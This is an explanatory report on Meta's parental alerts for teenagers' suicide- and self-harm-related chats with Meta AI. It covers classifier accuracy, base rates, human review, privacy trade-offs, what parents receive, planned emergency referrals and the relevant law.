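Meta added the review to spare parents needless distress, but under the ambiguity rule, reviewers must risk that distress when they are in doubt. Reviewers therefore probably throw out the obvious mistakes, such as a question about a novel, and let the doubtful cases through.

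### What Meta hasn't disclosed

Meta leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the system:

- **The model.** Meta hasn't named it or explained whether it assesses single messages, whole chats or several days of chats.
- **The threshold.** It is unclear how strong the signs have to be before the system flags a chat.
- **The error rates.** Meta hasn't published the system's precision or recall, or the number of alerts it has sent.
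- **The reviewers.** They could be employees or contractors, and Meta hasn't described their training.
- **What reviewers see.** They might read the whole conversation or only the flagged part, with or without the teenager's name.
- **The delay.** Meta gives no time limit for getting from a worrying message to an alert.
- **Storage.** Meta hasn't said how long it keeps a flagged chat, or what happens to one that reviewers dismiss.

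Meta has a good reason to keep the exact signals secret, because teenagers could use a published list to avoid being flagged. That reason doesn't apply to error rates, reviewers' training or the usual delay.

The delay could matter a great deal at night. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) examined what teenagers typed across all the apps on their phones and found that they were most likely to type something related to suicide between midnight and 6 a.m. If chats with Meta AI follow the same pattern, Meta needs reviewers working during those hours, or a chat from 2 a.m. could wait until morning.

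### How the search alerts differ

The older search alerts have a simpler trigger, which Meta has described in a little more detail. Meta says Instagram alerts a parent when a teenager tries "a few searches within a short period of time". These include searches for phrases that promote suicide or self-harm, phrases that suggest the teenager wants to harm themselves, and the words "suicide" and "self-harm". Instagram blocks these searches and shows helplines instead, but the attempts still count towards an alert. Meta hasn't given the exact number of searches or the length of the period.

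Meta chose that threshold after analysing how people search on Instagram and consulting its advisory group on suicide and self-harm. The company worried that too many needless alerts would make all alerts less useful.

Meta doesn't mention any such minimum for the AI chat alerts, so a single conversation can apparently be enough. The difference makes sense because a search contains only a few words, and repetition is one of the few clues that a teenager who types "suicide" isn't just doing homework or looking up a news story. A conversation usually provides more context, including what the teenager was talking about before and how they answered the chatbot's questions. Judging that context is harder than counting searches, which may be why Meta promises human review of flagged chats but doesn't mention it for searches.

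### How a classifier detects signs of risk

Meta hasn't explained how its detection system works, but classifiers for suicide risk usually share a basic design. People, ideally clinicians, read thousands of texts and label each one as showing risk or not. Developers use these labelled examples to train a model to score new texts, for instance from 0 to 1, on how likely they are to show risk. They then choose a threshold, and the classifier flags any text that scores above it.

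A lower threshold for flagging conversations catches more teenagers at risk (higher recall) but also flags more who aren't (lower precision).

Developers can also skip the training and give a large language model written instructions, perhaps with a few examples. The simplest alternative is to flag messages that contain words or phrases from a list. This is fast and takes little compute, and anyone can check why a message was flagged, but it doesn't account for what the writer meant.

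*CRADLE Bench* (2025), which tests models on texts labelled by clinicians, shows that models can balance precision and recall very differently. Qwen2.5-32B caught 96% of the texts with active, ongoing suicidal thoughts, and 73% of its flags for this were correct. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, caught only 56%, but 88% of its flags were correct. If a human reviewer checks every flag, Qwen2.5-32B is the better choice, because the reviewer can dismiss false alarms but never sees the cases a model misses.

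Classifiers also differ in how much of a conversation they take into account. Whether "I've decided" refers to suicide, for example, depends on what came before. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested models on Chinese group chats, showing them only part of each conversation at first. The models could recognise harmless chats from the first 30%, but they did poorly on chats involving a suicide attempt, the highest risk level, until they had most of the conversation. A system that assesses a chat only once, near the start, could therefore miss the most serious cases.

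### How accurate comparable systems are

No one outside Meta has published a test of its detection system. The closest evidence comes from studies of other systems.

Bloom and colleagues provide the most relevant data because they used text typed by real teenagers. Trained raters labelled 171,468 entries from 22 teenagers at high risk and found that 749 were related to suicide. The researchers then checked how many of those 749 they could find with their own word list for young people, and with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

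The other two studies in the table come largely from companies testing their own products. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters from the health technology company Verily, OpenAI and NVIDIA on 1,800 simulated messages. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. It used a language model to find chats about suicide or self-harm, and clinicians checked a random sample of 600 without knowing how the model had classified them.

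| System (none is Meta's) | Text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list for young people, Bloom and colleagues | Teenagers' real typing | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini, Bloom and colleagues | Teenagers' real typing | 86% | 36% |
| AI judge, Stamatis and colleagues | Real chats with Ash | 100% (6 of 6) | 55% (6 of 11) |
| Verily's filter, Nelson and colleagues | Simulated messages | 99% | 72% (projected) |
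| OpenAI's filter, Nelson and colleagues | Simulated messages | 42% | 90% (projected) |
| NVIDIA's filter, Nelson and colleagues | Simulated messages | 76% | 6% (projected) |

The projected figures assume that 2% of messages show a crisis. They cover all kinds of crises, including abuse and psychosis, some of which the OpenAI and NVIDIA filters weren't designed to detect.

Verily's results look the best, but its test was easy. About 91% of the crisis messages expressed the risk directly, and each message was tested without any surrounding conversation. On a second set of 794 messages written by people, the filter caught 98% of the crisis messages but wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones, compared with under 1% in the first set. At that false-alarm rate, only about 12% of the messages it flagged would be real crises, down from 72%.

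Ash's judge had perfect recall, but on only six conversations, so its true recall could be as low as 54%. Ash also has a separate safety classifier, which is probably closer to what Meta uses because it runs while people are using the product. In a wider check of 20,000 conversations, that classifier missed 80 that clinicians confirmed were about suicide or self-harm. It caught 456 of the other conversations the judge had flagged. Even if all 456 were genuine, it would have found only about 85% of the genuine cases among the judge's flags. The chatbot itself still gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations.

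Passive suicidal thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up, may be especially hard to detect. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tested how well language models and ready-made moderation tools could sort texts by severity. None had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, above 0.324 for passive thoughts, a category with only 54 texts. In *CRADLE Bench*, however, the best of nine models reached 0.826 for ongoing passive thoughts. The two tests used different texts and labels, so a good score on one is weak evidence of how a system would do elsewhere.

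Meta's system may well beat most of these results. Several of the studies used small or ageing models, and Meta can train on far more text than academic researchers can. But its task is harder than some of these tests, because it has to find the few teenagers at risk among a huge number of ordinary chats.

### Jokes, fiction, slang and worried friends

A classifier can correctly identify a message as being about suicide even when the teenager who wrote it isn't suicidal. Bloom and colleagues had staff read all 8,247 entries that their word list flagged in one group of high-risk teenagers, and 53% were about suicide. Of those, the researchers estimated that 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration, and 14.5% sincerely expressed the teenager's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour, which is about 8% of all the flagged entries.

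Jokes are a problem because teenagers often use the language of suicide to complain about small things like homework. In this study, teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour made suicide jokes about as often as those without one, so joking was a poor indicator of who was at risk. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to pick out the sincere, current statements about the teenager's own risk, it found 65% of them, and only 34% of its picks were correct. A newer model would probably do better. Teenagers may also joke less with a chatbot than with their friends.

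Slang makes this harder because the same expression can be a joke in one message and serious in the next. New expressions also appear all the time, so a word list quickly goes out of date. A language model can often work out what an unfamiliar term means from the sentence around it, but it may still misjudge the tone.

Fiction is likely to come up more with a chatbot than in text messages, because people use chatbots to write stories and do schoolwork. A student who asks for help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* will mention suicide several times, but a reviewer should find that case easy to dismiss. A teenager's own story about a character who wants to die is much harder to judge, since it may be invented or may describe real feelings. Under Meta's rule, a reviewer who can't tell should alert the parent.

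A teenager may also ask the chatbot how to help a friend. Meta's alerts are for teenagers who may themselves be at risk, so this chat shouldn't normally trigger one. If it did, the alert would go to the worried teenager's parent, who may not know the friend's family. But a teenager who is worried about a friend may also be at risk. In the study, participants with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour had about three times the odds of writing messages of support to someone else who was suicidal.

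A reviewer can judge whether a teenager seems to mean what they wrote, but can't reliably predict whether they will act on it. *In their own words*, a set of case studies, examined what five teenagers typed before they went to hospital in a suicidal crisis. Four of them used more suicide-related language in the preceding ten days, but they also used such language when they weren't in acute danger.

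### How rare these conversations are

The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on the base rate, the share of chats that show real risk. If very few do, even a small error rate on the harmless chats will produce more false alerts than true ones.

Meta hasn't published a base rate for its chatbot. The best-known estimate for another chatbot comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). According to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, OpenAI found that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week.

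This figure doesn't directly apply to Meta AI. It counts people, and since one person can have many chats in a week, the share of chats is probably lower. It covers ChatGPT users in general, while Meta's alerts cover only teenagers. It also leaves out people who only hint at suicide, whom Meta says it wants to catch.

In other studies, the rate varied with who was writing. Clinicians found suicide or self-harm content in 1% of the random sample of Ash chats, which is unsurprising for an app that people use for their mental health. Among the teenagers whom Bloom and colleagues studied, 0.44% of entries in the high-risk group were related to suicide, compared with 0.06% in a younger group with fewer current suicidal thoughts. The word list's F1 score fell from 0.68 in the high-risk group to 0.40 in the younger group, probably because the younger group had so few suicide-related entries. The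 teenagers who use Meta AI are a broad group, so suicide and self-harm content is probably rare in their conversations too.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented figures to show the effect of Meta's ambiguity rule, because Meta hasn't published real ones.

Suppose teenagers have 1,000,000 chats with a chatbot, and 2,000 of those chats (0.2%) show a real risk of suicide or self-harm. A classifier with 90% recall flags 1,800 of the 2,000 and misses 200. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,000 chats, or 9,980. Although this classifier is good by the standards of the studies above, only 1,800 of its 11,780 flags are correct, a precision of about 15%.

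If Meta sent an alert for every flagged chat, about 85% of the alerts would be false, so it has people review the chats first. Strict reviewers, who send an alert only when they are fairly confident, send one for 80% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones. Cautious reviewers, who send an alert even when they are unsure, send one for 98% of the true cases and 30% of the false ones.

| | Classifier alone | With strict reviewers | With cautious reviewers |
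|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about a teenager at risk | 1,800 | 1,440 | 1,764 |
| False alerts | 9,980 | 499 | 2,994 |
| Total alerts | 11,780 | 1,939 | 4,758 |
| Precision | 15% | 74% | 37% |
| Overall recall | 90% | 72% | 88% |

Both kinds of reviewer improve precision a lot, but the strict ones dismiss 360 chats in which the teenager was at risk, compared with 36 for the cautious ones.

### What the ambiguity rule gains and costs

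Under Meta's rule, reviewers should act roughly like the cautious ones in the example. There, switching from strict to cautious review alerts parents to another 324 chats that show real risk. It also sends 2,495 more false alerts, or between seven and eight for each extra true one.

That many false alerts could be acceptable if a true alert can lead to help for a suicidal teenager and a false one leads to an awkward talk. They seem harder to justify if they damage trust at home or lead parents to ignore the next alert. In this example, an alert is more likely to be false than true, but it is still far too likely to be true for a parent to dismiss.

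The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how many chats show real risk. If only 200 of the million chats did, and everything else stayed the same, the cautious reviewers would send about 3,200 alerts, of which only 6% would be correct. For the strict reviewers, 22% would be correct. A rule that seems sensible at one base rate can therefore send parents mostly false alarms at another, and Meta may be the only one that knows the actual rate.

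Reviewers never see the 200 chats that the classifier missed, so caution at the review stage can't help with those. To catch more of them, Meta would have to lower the classifier's threshold and give its reviewers more to read. At three minutes per chat, the 11,780 flags in the example would already take nearly 600 hours to review. Meta therefore has a financial reason to set the threshold higher than caution alone would suggest. Its promise to err on the side of caution seems to be about ambiguous intent and may not cover the threshold.

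The example also assumes that reviewers are good at telling true cases from false ones. Bloom and colleagues found some support for this. Entries that people had confirmed as suicide-related better distinguished teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour from those without one than entries the word list had only flagged. Nelson and colleagues also recommend human review, because even the best filters produce many false alarms when the thing they look for is rare.

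How well reviewers agree seems to depend on the material. Two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on Verily's simulated messages, most of which were explicit. Reviewers of real conversations with Ash agreed in 97% of the 343 cases they assessed. But the clinicians who read teenagers' typing for Bloom and colleagues found it hard to recognise true suicidal intent without knowing more about the situation, even when a statement seemed serious. Meta's reviewers will face many such cases, because their judgment matters most when chats are ambiguous.

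### The privacy cost of review

Human reviewers are strangers reading conversations that teenagers may have thought were private, and most of those teenagers probably won't be at risk. In the worked example, about 85% of the chats that reviewers read are false positives. The ambiguity rule affects how many chats lead to an alert, but it doesn't change this share, because reviewers read every flagged chat before deciding.

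The main alternative is to send alerts automatically. No stranger would read the chats, but in the example 9,980 of the alerts would be false, compared with 2,994 under cautious review. Most teenagers would presumably rather have a stranger read a misunderstood joke than have their parents alerted to it. Review therefore seems better, as long as Meta limits who sees the chats and what reviewers can do with them.

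Supporters of the alerts have mostly discussed teenagers' privacy from their parents. ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026) emphasises that parents can't see the full AI conversation. Larry Magid, who runs ConnectSafely, said in Meta's announcement that the company had struck "the right balance" between teenagers' privacy and parents' need to know. Neither discusses how the review itself reduces teenagers' privacy.

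Meta could better protect teenagers' privacy by hiding names from reviewers or showing them only part of a chat. Hiding names would probably do little harm to accuracy. Showing less of the chat would make it harder to recognise a joke or a story, and under the ambiguity rule, a reviewer who lacks context should send more alerts. Parents could then receive more false alerts.

It is also unclear whose chats reviewers read. Meta doesn't need to review chats from teenagers without parental supervision on their accounts to send these alerts, but it may need to check a wider range of chats for its planned emergency referrals.

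Flagging may affect some groups of teenagers more than others. The word list that Bloom and colleagues tested flagged more text from girls, white teenagers, younger teenagers and those in sexual or gender minorities. The researchers couldn't tell whether these groups wrote about suicide more often or the list was biased. Meta could check its own system for such differences, but it hasn't published any results.

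### Teenagers who change their wording

Shauna Pomerantz's main worry about the alerts is that young people are very good at finding words that "don't trip the wires", CTV News reported. She said this would be "a hole or a flaw in the system".

Bloom and colleagues note that young people often know about monitoring and change their language to avoid it, so developers have to keep updating their systems. They also warn that teenagers may disclose less or move to platforms with less monitoring. Meta told supervised teenagers about the search alerts before launching them, which was fair to the teenagers but also gave them a reason to be careful about what they searched for.

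A modern language model should be harder to fool than a word list, because it can use the rest of the conversation to work out what an unfamiliar expression means. But this can still fail. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who had explained a private code for their feelings, and the safety classifier missed later messages that used only the code. Any system will also miss what a teenager chooses not to tell the chatbot.

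The alerts will probably still catch many teenagers who aren't trying to hide anything, including some who may want an adult to find out. Those who reword their messages are likely to be the ones who most want to keep their parents from knowing, and some may be at serious risk.

Meta will have trouble finding out how many teenagers it misses this way. It can estimate precision from the chats reviewers already read, but to measure recall, it would have to look for risk among chats the system didn't flag. Stamatis and colleagues did this with 600 randomly chosen conversations. Clinicians read them and found only six that showed risk, in an app where such chats are relatively common. At the 0.2% rate in the worked example, reviewers would need to read about 50,000 chats to find 100 that showed real risk, and nearly all the others would belong to teenagers who weren't in danger.

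## What the parent receives

If a reviewer approves an alert, Meta tells the supervising parent that the teenager's chat with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, and offers expert advice on how to talk about it. The parent can't read the chat. Meta's announcement doesn't include the wording of the notice, and most of what it has disclosed about how its alerts arrive and look concerns the older search alerts.

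### How the alert arrives

Meta sends search alerts by email, text or WhatsApp, depending on which contact details it has for the parent. It also sends a notification in the app. Tapping the notification opens a full-screen message, where the parent learns that the teenager's repeated Instagram searches about suicide or self-harm triggered the alert. The parent can then open the expert resources.

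AI chat alerts probably arrive in the same way, but Meta hasn't confirmed this. In February it described the alerts it was planning for AI chats as "similar", and it already has a system for reaching these parents. But the July announcement doesn't specify a channel or describe how the alert looks on screen. Social Media Today, which referred to a sequence of images of the feature, described an alert with links to support resources but didn't mention how it reaches the parent. ABC News reported that the feature is called "Parent Alerts".

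The channel affects how soon a parent finds out. A parent who rarely opens Instagram could miss an in-app notification for days but would probably see a text within the hour. If Meta does use the same channels, a parent whose account has an old email address and no phone number may get only the in-app notification. Parents may want to check their contact details in advance.

It is also unclear how much a parent can read before opening the alert. If the preview on a locked phone mentions suicide, a sibling or a colleague could see it. If the preview only asks the parent to open the app, they may put it off, especially if they already get routine supervision notices.

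### What the alert leaves out

The alert doesn't include the teenager's exact message, The Next Web reported, citing the technology site CNET. ConnectSafely also distinguishes the alerts from parental access to the full conversation. Meta seems to have followed the approach it took with searches. Tucker writes in *What The Tech* that a search alert tells the parent that the teenager looked for content about suicide or self-harm but doesn't reveal the search terms.

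Parents may get some context about why teenagers bring up suicide and self-harm. *Meta Will Now Tell Parents If Their Teen Talks To AI* (Vaswani, 2026) paraphrases a Meta help page as saying that teenagers discuss these topics for many reasons, such as curiosity, school research or helping a friend, and that an alert doesn't necessarily mean a teenager is in crisis. Vaswani's site is a marketing blog, so this is weak evidence of the page's wording, but it fits Meta's admission that some alerts will be mistaken. Parents who see this explanation may be less likely to panic, but if it appears only on a help page, most probably won't read it before they talk to their child.

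Meta hasn't said whether the alert gives any of the following details:

- **The date of the chat.** The time the alert arrives is only a rough guide, because the review causes a delay of unknown length. A parent who gets an alert on Thursday morning may not know whether the chat took place the night before or earlier in the week.
- **The app.** The alerts cover chats in more than one app, according to The News International's *Meta to alert parents if teens discuss self-harm with AI* (2026). The message in a search alert names Instagram, but the one for AI chats may not name an app. A parent who wants to look at the conversation together with the teenager would need to know where to find it.
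- **The seriousness of the risk.** Meta hasn't described different alerts for different levels of risk. Since reviewers also approve alerts when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, the same notice could follow a clear statement about suicide or a remark that may have been a joke.

### What the teenager is told

Meta tells teenagers that the alerts exist. Social Media Today reported that Meta would notify teenage users about the July update, as it had for the search alerts.

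Meta hasn't said whether it tells a teenager when it alerts their parents about a chat. Its description of the search alerts covers only the messages to parents. If the AI chat alerts work the same way, a teenager may first learn about an alert when a parent brings it up. Some will have forgotten the general notice by then, or never read it.

A teenager who is told that an alert has gone out can prepare for the conversation, start it, or explain a misunderstanding before it turns into an argument. But the notice might frighten someone who is already in distress, particularly if it arrives when nobody else is awake. A teenager who is afraid of the supervising parent would gain the most from a warning but might also be the most alarmed by it.

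When Meta AI gives supervised teenagers a helpline during a chat, it could also give them a more general warning that a parent may get an alert. It couldn't say whether an alert will follow, because a reviewer wouldn't have read the chat yet. Some teenagers would probably stop talking at that point, but the others would know that the conversation might not stay private. Meta hasn't said whether the chatbot does this.

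### How topic insights differ

Topic insights are a separate tool that parents have to open themselves. In Family Center, a parent opens the teenager's dashboard, finds the section on AI interactions and taps "Topic insights". The tool lists up to ten topics that the teenager has raised with Meta AI in the last seven days. It doesn't show the teenager's messages or the chatbot's replies. The teenager can see the same topics.

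The topics are broad. Meta sorts chats into categories such as Academics, Entertainment, Relationships, and Health and Well-being, each with its own subtopics. The Health and Well-being subtopics are physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. No category or subtopic is for suicide or self-harm.

If a teenager raises any one subtopic, Meta shows the parent the main topic with every possible subtopic beside it. A question about a sprained ankle could therefore put "substance use and recovery" in front of a parent. Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking* reports slightly different labels, including "Fitness" and "Mental Health", so Meta may have changed them or may use different ones in the app. Seeing "Mental Health" on the list doesn't mean the teenager asked about it.

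An empty list can also mislead parents. Meta may show "No topics available yet" even if the teenager has sent many messages, because they were too short or vague to categorise.

Parents can see a topic even if the chatbot declined to discuss it, according to ChatAI's *Meta Adds AI Monitoring Tools to Teen Accounts for Parents*. A conversation about self-harm that ended with a helpline number would therefore probably be listed, but only under a heading that also covers colds and exercise.

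### One conversation in each tool

In a hypothetical case, a supervised 15-year-old asks Meta AI for help with a history essay on Monday. Late on Wednesday, she tells it that her friends have stopped speaking to her, that she isn't sleeping, and that she has been thinking about hurting herself. Meta AI gives her a helpline and encourages her to talk to a parent. Meta's system flags the chat, and a reviewer approves an alert. The table shows what her father would probably see.

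| Tool | What he would see | What he wouldn't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI chat alert | A notice that her chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, with expert resources | Her words or the chatbot's reply |
| Topic insights | Academics, Relationships, and Health and Well-being, each with its standard subtopics | Any mention of self-harm, or which messages the topics came from |
| Search alert | Nothing, because she didn't search for these terms on Instagram | Anything she told the chatbot |

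He would learn only from the AI chat alert that something may be seriously wrong. If he checked topic insights on Thursday without having seen the alert, he might assume she had asked about a school project, a friend and a cold. By the end of the following week, Wednesday's topics would have dropped off the list unless she had raised them again.

The two tools are more useful together. After the alert, he might notice Relationships on the list and ask how things are going with her friends. He would be guessing, though, because the same topic would appear if she had asked how to cheer up a classmate. The list also wouldn't show whether she had talked about her friends and self-harm in the same conversation.

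### The advice for parents

Meta promises "expert resources" with each alert, but its announcement doesn't name the people who wrote them, and Meta hasn't said that its advisory group on suicide and self-harm did. The announcement also doesn't quote any of the advice, so the public can't see what Meta advises parents to say or do first when they get an alert.

Meta wrote a guide, *Social Media & Suicide Prevention* (2024), that covers both finding help and giving it. The guide is more than two years older than the AI chat alerts, and Meta hasn't said whether the alerts link to it.

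Meta's most detailed published advice about teenagers and its chatbot is a set of 11 conversation starters. Meta developed them with the Cyberbullying Research Center, a US research group, to go with topic insights. Each has a question for the teenager and a tip for the parent. One question is whether the teenager has ever asked an AI something because it felt easier than asking a person. The tip suggests telling a teenager who opens up that their parent is always safe to talk to and won't judge. Another tip is to look at the topic list together, so that the teenager doesn't feel the parent is trying to catch them out. Meta also advises parents to try not to react with alarm if a sensitive topic comes up.

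Staying calm and not judging should also help after an alert. But Meta wrote these tips for everyday conversations about AI, and some would be poor advice in a possible crisis. If a teenager brushes off a question about whether they would report an uncomfortable reply from an AI, Meta advises parents not to press. A parent who has just received an alert about suicide shouldn't drop the subject so easily. In another tip, Meta reassures teenagers that it is fine to work some things out on their own or with friends, which is true of most problems but not of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

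Good resources could help parents a lot, because many won't know how to start the conversation. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, welcomed the guidance that comes with the search alerts and noted that conversations about mental health can be difficult. When the alerts reached Facebook in October, ABC 10 News San Diego asked parents how prepared they were for the conversation that follows an alert.

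Parents in the United States who think their child may be in danger can call or text 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, without waiting for Meta's advice. In an emergency, 9to5Mac also tells readers to call 911 or go to an emergency room.

### Should parents see the conversation?

Larry Magid of ConnectSafely, who pressed Meta to adopt this approach, argues that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if their child may be at risk of self-harm. Sending an alert without a transcript is a compromise that informs parents of the risk and lets the teenager decide how much detail to share.

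There are other reasons to withhold the chat. Teenagers may tell a chatbot about their sexuality, a friend's secret or a fight with the parent who would receive the transcript. A teenager who describes abuse at home could be in more danger if the abuser read about it. Teenagers who expect a parent to read every word may also stop confiding in the chatbot, which would leave Meta with nothing to flag. If alerts included the chat, each mistaken alert would expose a private conversation for no good reason.

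The main objection to a general notice is that a parent can't judge urgency from it. A father who gets the alert at work has to decide whether to drive home immediately or wait and bring it up at dinner. If he could read the chat, he might see that his daughter had described a plan for that evening, or that she had been writing a short story. The transcript would therefore help most when the danger is immediate or when there is none.

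Early critics doubted that the alerts would be useful, though they didn't ask Meta to share transcripts. John Ackerman, a clinical expert, warned that the alerts could become "lip service" unless they were easy to use and led to real action, according to The Next Web. Alerts are harder to act on if they give no idea of what happened or when.

The advocacy group Fairplay was more sceptical. In its *Statement on Meta AI Teen Self-Harm Alerts to Supervising Parents* (2026), attorney Brendan Bouffard called the alerts a step in the right direction but saw little reason for parents to trust that they would work as advertised. He cited an earlier Fairplay report, which found that two-thirds of Meta's safety tools for Instagram Teen Accounts were ineffective or didn't exist. That report doesn't cover the AI chat alerts, so it gives a reason to test them but doesn't show that they fail. Fairplay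 had already objected to topic insights in April, when its *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See Topics Their Teens Ask* (2026) accused Meta of putting the burden of protecting children on parents. An alert with no details adds to that burden because the parent has to find out the rest.

Meta could make the alerts more useful without sharing the transcript. Adding the date and the app would reduce the teenager's privacy very little. Meta could also tell the parent whether the reviewer found the teenager's intent clear or ambiguous, which reviewers already have to consider under the rule for doubtful cases. That would be riskier, because some parents would take "ambiguous" to mean safe. But parents who aren't told have to make the same judgment with less information than the reviewer had.

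## Contact with emergency services

When Meta launched the parental alerts in July 2026, it was still "building the ability" to contact emergency services about conversations with Meta AI. The Canadian Press story on CTV News began by reporting that Meta had launched tools to alert both parents and first responders, but then explained that Meta was still working on the part for responders. ConnectSafely noted at the time that Meta hadn't given details about when or how it would start contacting emergency services.

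Meta doesn't appear to have announced a launch in any country by early December. It could be running an unannounced trial, but families shouldn't rely on Meta AI to send help. Anyone who thinks a person is in immediate danger should call emergency services themselves.

### How referrals would differ from parental alerts

Meta's July announcement describes the planned referrals in a few sentences, which is enough for a rough comparison.

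| | AI chat alert | Planned emergency referral |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears from Meta | The supervising parent | Emergency services |
| Whose chats count | Supervised teenagers' | Adults' and teenagers' |
| What triggers it | Signs of a risk of suicide or self-harm | Signs of an imminent risk of suicide |
| What happens if intent is unclear | Meta alerts the parent | Not disclosed |
| Whether a person reviews the chat first | Yes | Not disclosed, though Meta does this for posts |
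| Where it applies | Four countries at launch | Not disclosed |

A teenager who talks about self-harm but shows no sign of an imminent suicide attempt could therefore trigger a parental alert but not a referral to emergency services. Meta doesn't mention parental supervision as a condition for referrals, which also apply to adults. Referrals could therefore reach the many teenagers who have no supervising parent, but only when a suicide attempt seems imminent. Their parents might not learn that anything was wrong until the police arrived.

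If a teenager is supervised, a single chat could lead Meta to both alert the parent and contact the emergency services. Meta hasn't said whether it would do these at the same time. That would usually make sense because a parent in the next room could reach the teenager faster than an ambulance, though perhaps not if the teenager has described abuse by that parent.

The rule for ambiguous chats would not work well for referrals, because a mistaken referral could bring police to someone's home, which is more serious than the awkward talk a mistaken alert may lead to.

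### How Meta handles posts

Meta says the new referrals will build on its work on Facebook and Instagram, where it already contacts emergency services about posts. Advisory Board (2019) traces the expansion of that work to early 2017, when several people live-streamed their suicides on Facebook. Meta's *Suicide prevention* and the company's older posts describe a process with roughly these steps:

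1. Another user reports a post or live video, or Meta's software flags it.
2. Software sorts the reports so that reviewers see the most urgent ones first.
3. A trained member of Meta's Community Operations team reviews the post and judges whether the person is at risk.
4. If the danger doesn't seem imminent, Meta may show the person helpline numbers and suggest contacting a friend. If it does, Meta contacts emergency services.
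5. Meta gives the responders information that can help them find the person.
6. Police or other responders visit the person to carry out a wellness check.

People can report a friend's post on Instagram without the friend finding out, according to Meta's *I'm worried about someone after seeing content they've shared*.

The software was first built to catch posts that nobody reported or that people reported too late. Early versions flagged too many harmless posts, such as complaints about homework. According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), engineers improved it by training it on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless, which helped it distinguish figures of speech from real warnings. The software also used the day and time of a post, because experts told the company that people often contemplate suicide in the early morning and on Sundays.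 Meta has since marked Card's description as possibly outdated.

Sorting the reports seems to have saved time. Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, wrote that reports the software marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. Rosen also described a tool that helps reviewers find contact details for the right responders, since a reviewer may be on a different continent from the person in danger.

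Police in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, have received alerts from Meta since 2022, and they provide the clearest example of what Meta sends to responders. PTI's *UP Police saves man after Meta flags suicide post on Instagram* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Meta gave the state police headquarters a man's video, mobile number and location details. Headquarters passed them to a district office, which called the local station. In South Carolina, a Facebook employee gave police the coordinates of a man's phone, according to TheBlaze's retelling of a New York Times story.

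*Meta Flagged A Suicide Post. Police Had Minutes To Save The Man* (Srivastava, 2026) describes an alert that reached the Uttar Pradesh police by email at 11:48 p.m., minutes after a 22-year-old posted a video. Meta doesn't publish its criteria for "imminent" danger, so outsiders can't tell how serious a post has to be before a reviewer contacts the police.

### What the 19,000 referrals show

Meta made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025, or about 52 a day worldwide, so it already has a substantial operation to build on when it extends referrals to chats. But the figure measures only how often Meta contacted responders, not how many people they found, how many were in danger, or how many were alive a month later. Meta also hasn't broken the figure down by country, by age, or by whether users reported the posts or only software detected them.

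The programme's growth is also hard to measure. Rosen reported over 100 wellness checks in a month in 2017, and Card reported over 1,000 by September 2018, but both counted only cases that the company's software had detected. The 2025 figure presumably also includes cases reported by users.

The Uttar Pradesh police do publish a count of outcomes. They told Srivastava that they had prevented 1,597 suicide attempts between January 2023 and November 2025. NDTV (2026) reported that, by the end of May 2026, the police put the number of lives saved since January 2023 at 3,011. If both figures count the same thing, the police saved 1,414 people in the last six months of that period, and the monthly average rose roughly fivefold, from about 46 to about 236. Meta may have sent far more alerts, or the police may have changed what they count.

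Even a consistent count would probably overstate the number of lives saved. Many people who post about suicide don't attempt it, and some who do attempt it survive without police help. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare people Meta referred with similar people it didn't.

### What the law allows in the United States

The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, generally bars companies that carry or store people's messages from handing over the contents, but it has an exception for emergencies. According to the text on FindLaw, a provider can disclose communications to a government body if it believes in good faith that "any person" is in danger of dying or being badly hurt and that the emergency leaves no time to wait. A matching exception in the U.S. Code covers customer records, which would include details such as a name or phone number.

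"Any person" includes the user who wrote the message, so the exception covers suicide as well as threats to others. It allows a company to disclose messages without a court order but doesn't require it to. When Congress was considering a looser version of the exception, a legal commentary on FindLaw objected that companies could disclose sensitive messages without court oversight or notice to the customer. The rule at that time required "immediate danger", which the current text does not. If Meta discloses messages only when the risk is imminent, it will be applying a stricter standard than the law requires.

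The emergency exception for messages covers only disclosures to government bodies, such as the police, so it wouldn't let Meta share a chat with a private crisis service. But the law lets a provider give customer records to anyone outside government. Meta might therefore be able to give a crisis service a user's phone number, but not what the user had written unless the user agreed.

Congress wrote the law with messages between people in mind, and it is debatable whether it covers conversations with a company's own chatbot. This probably makes little difference to emergency referrals, because Meta could share the chats with the police under the exception if the law covers them, and the law's ban on disclosure wouldn't apply if it doesn't.

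### Limits in the EU and the UK

In Europe, detection has been more of a problem than contacting the police. Facebook excluded the EU when it began expanding its detection software beyond the United States in 2017. In November 2020, Instagram brought the technology to the EU and the UK with only some of the features it used elsewhere. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, complained that this made it harder to connect people with emergency services, according to the Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK*.

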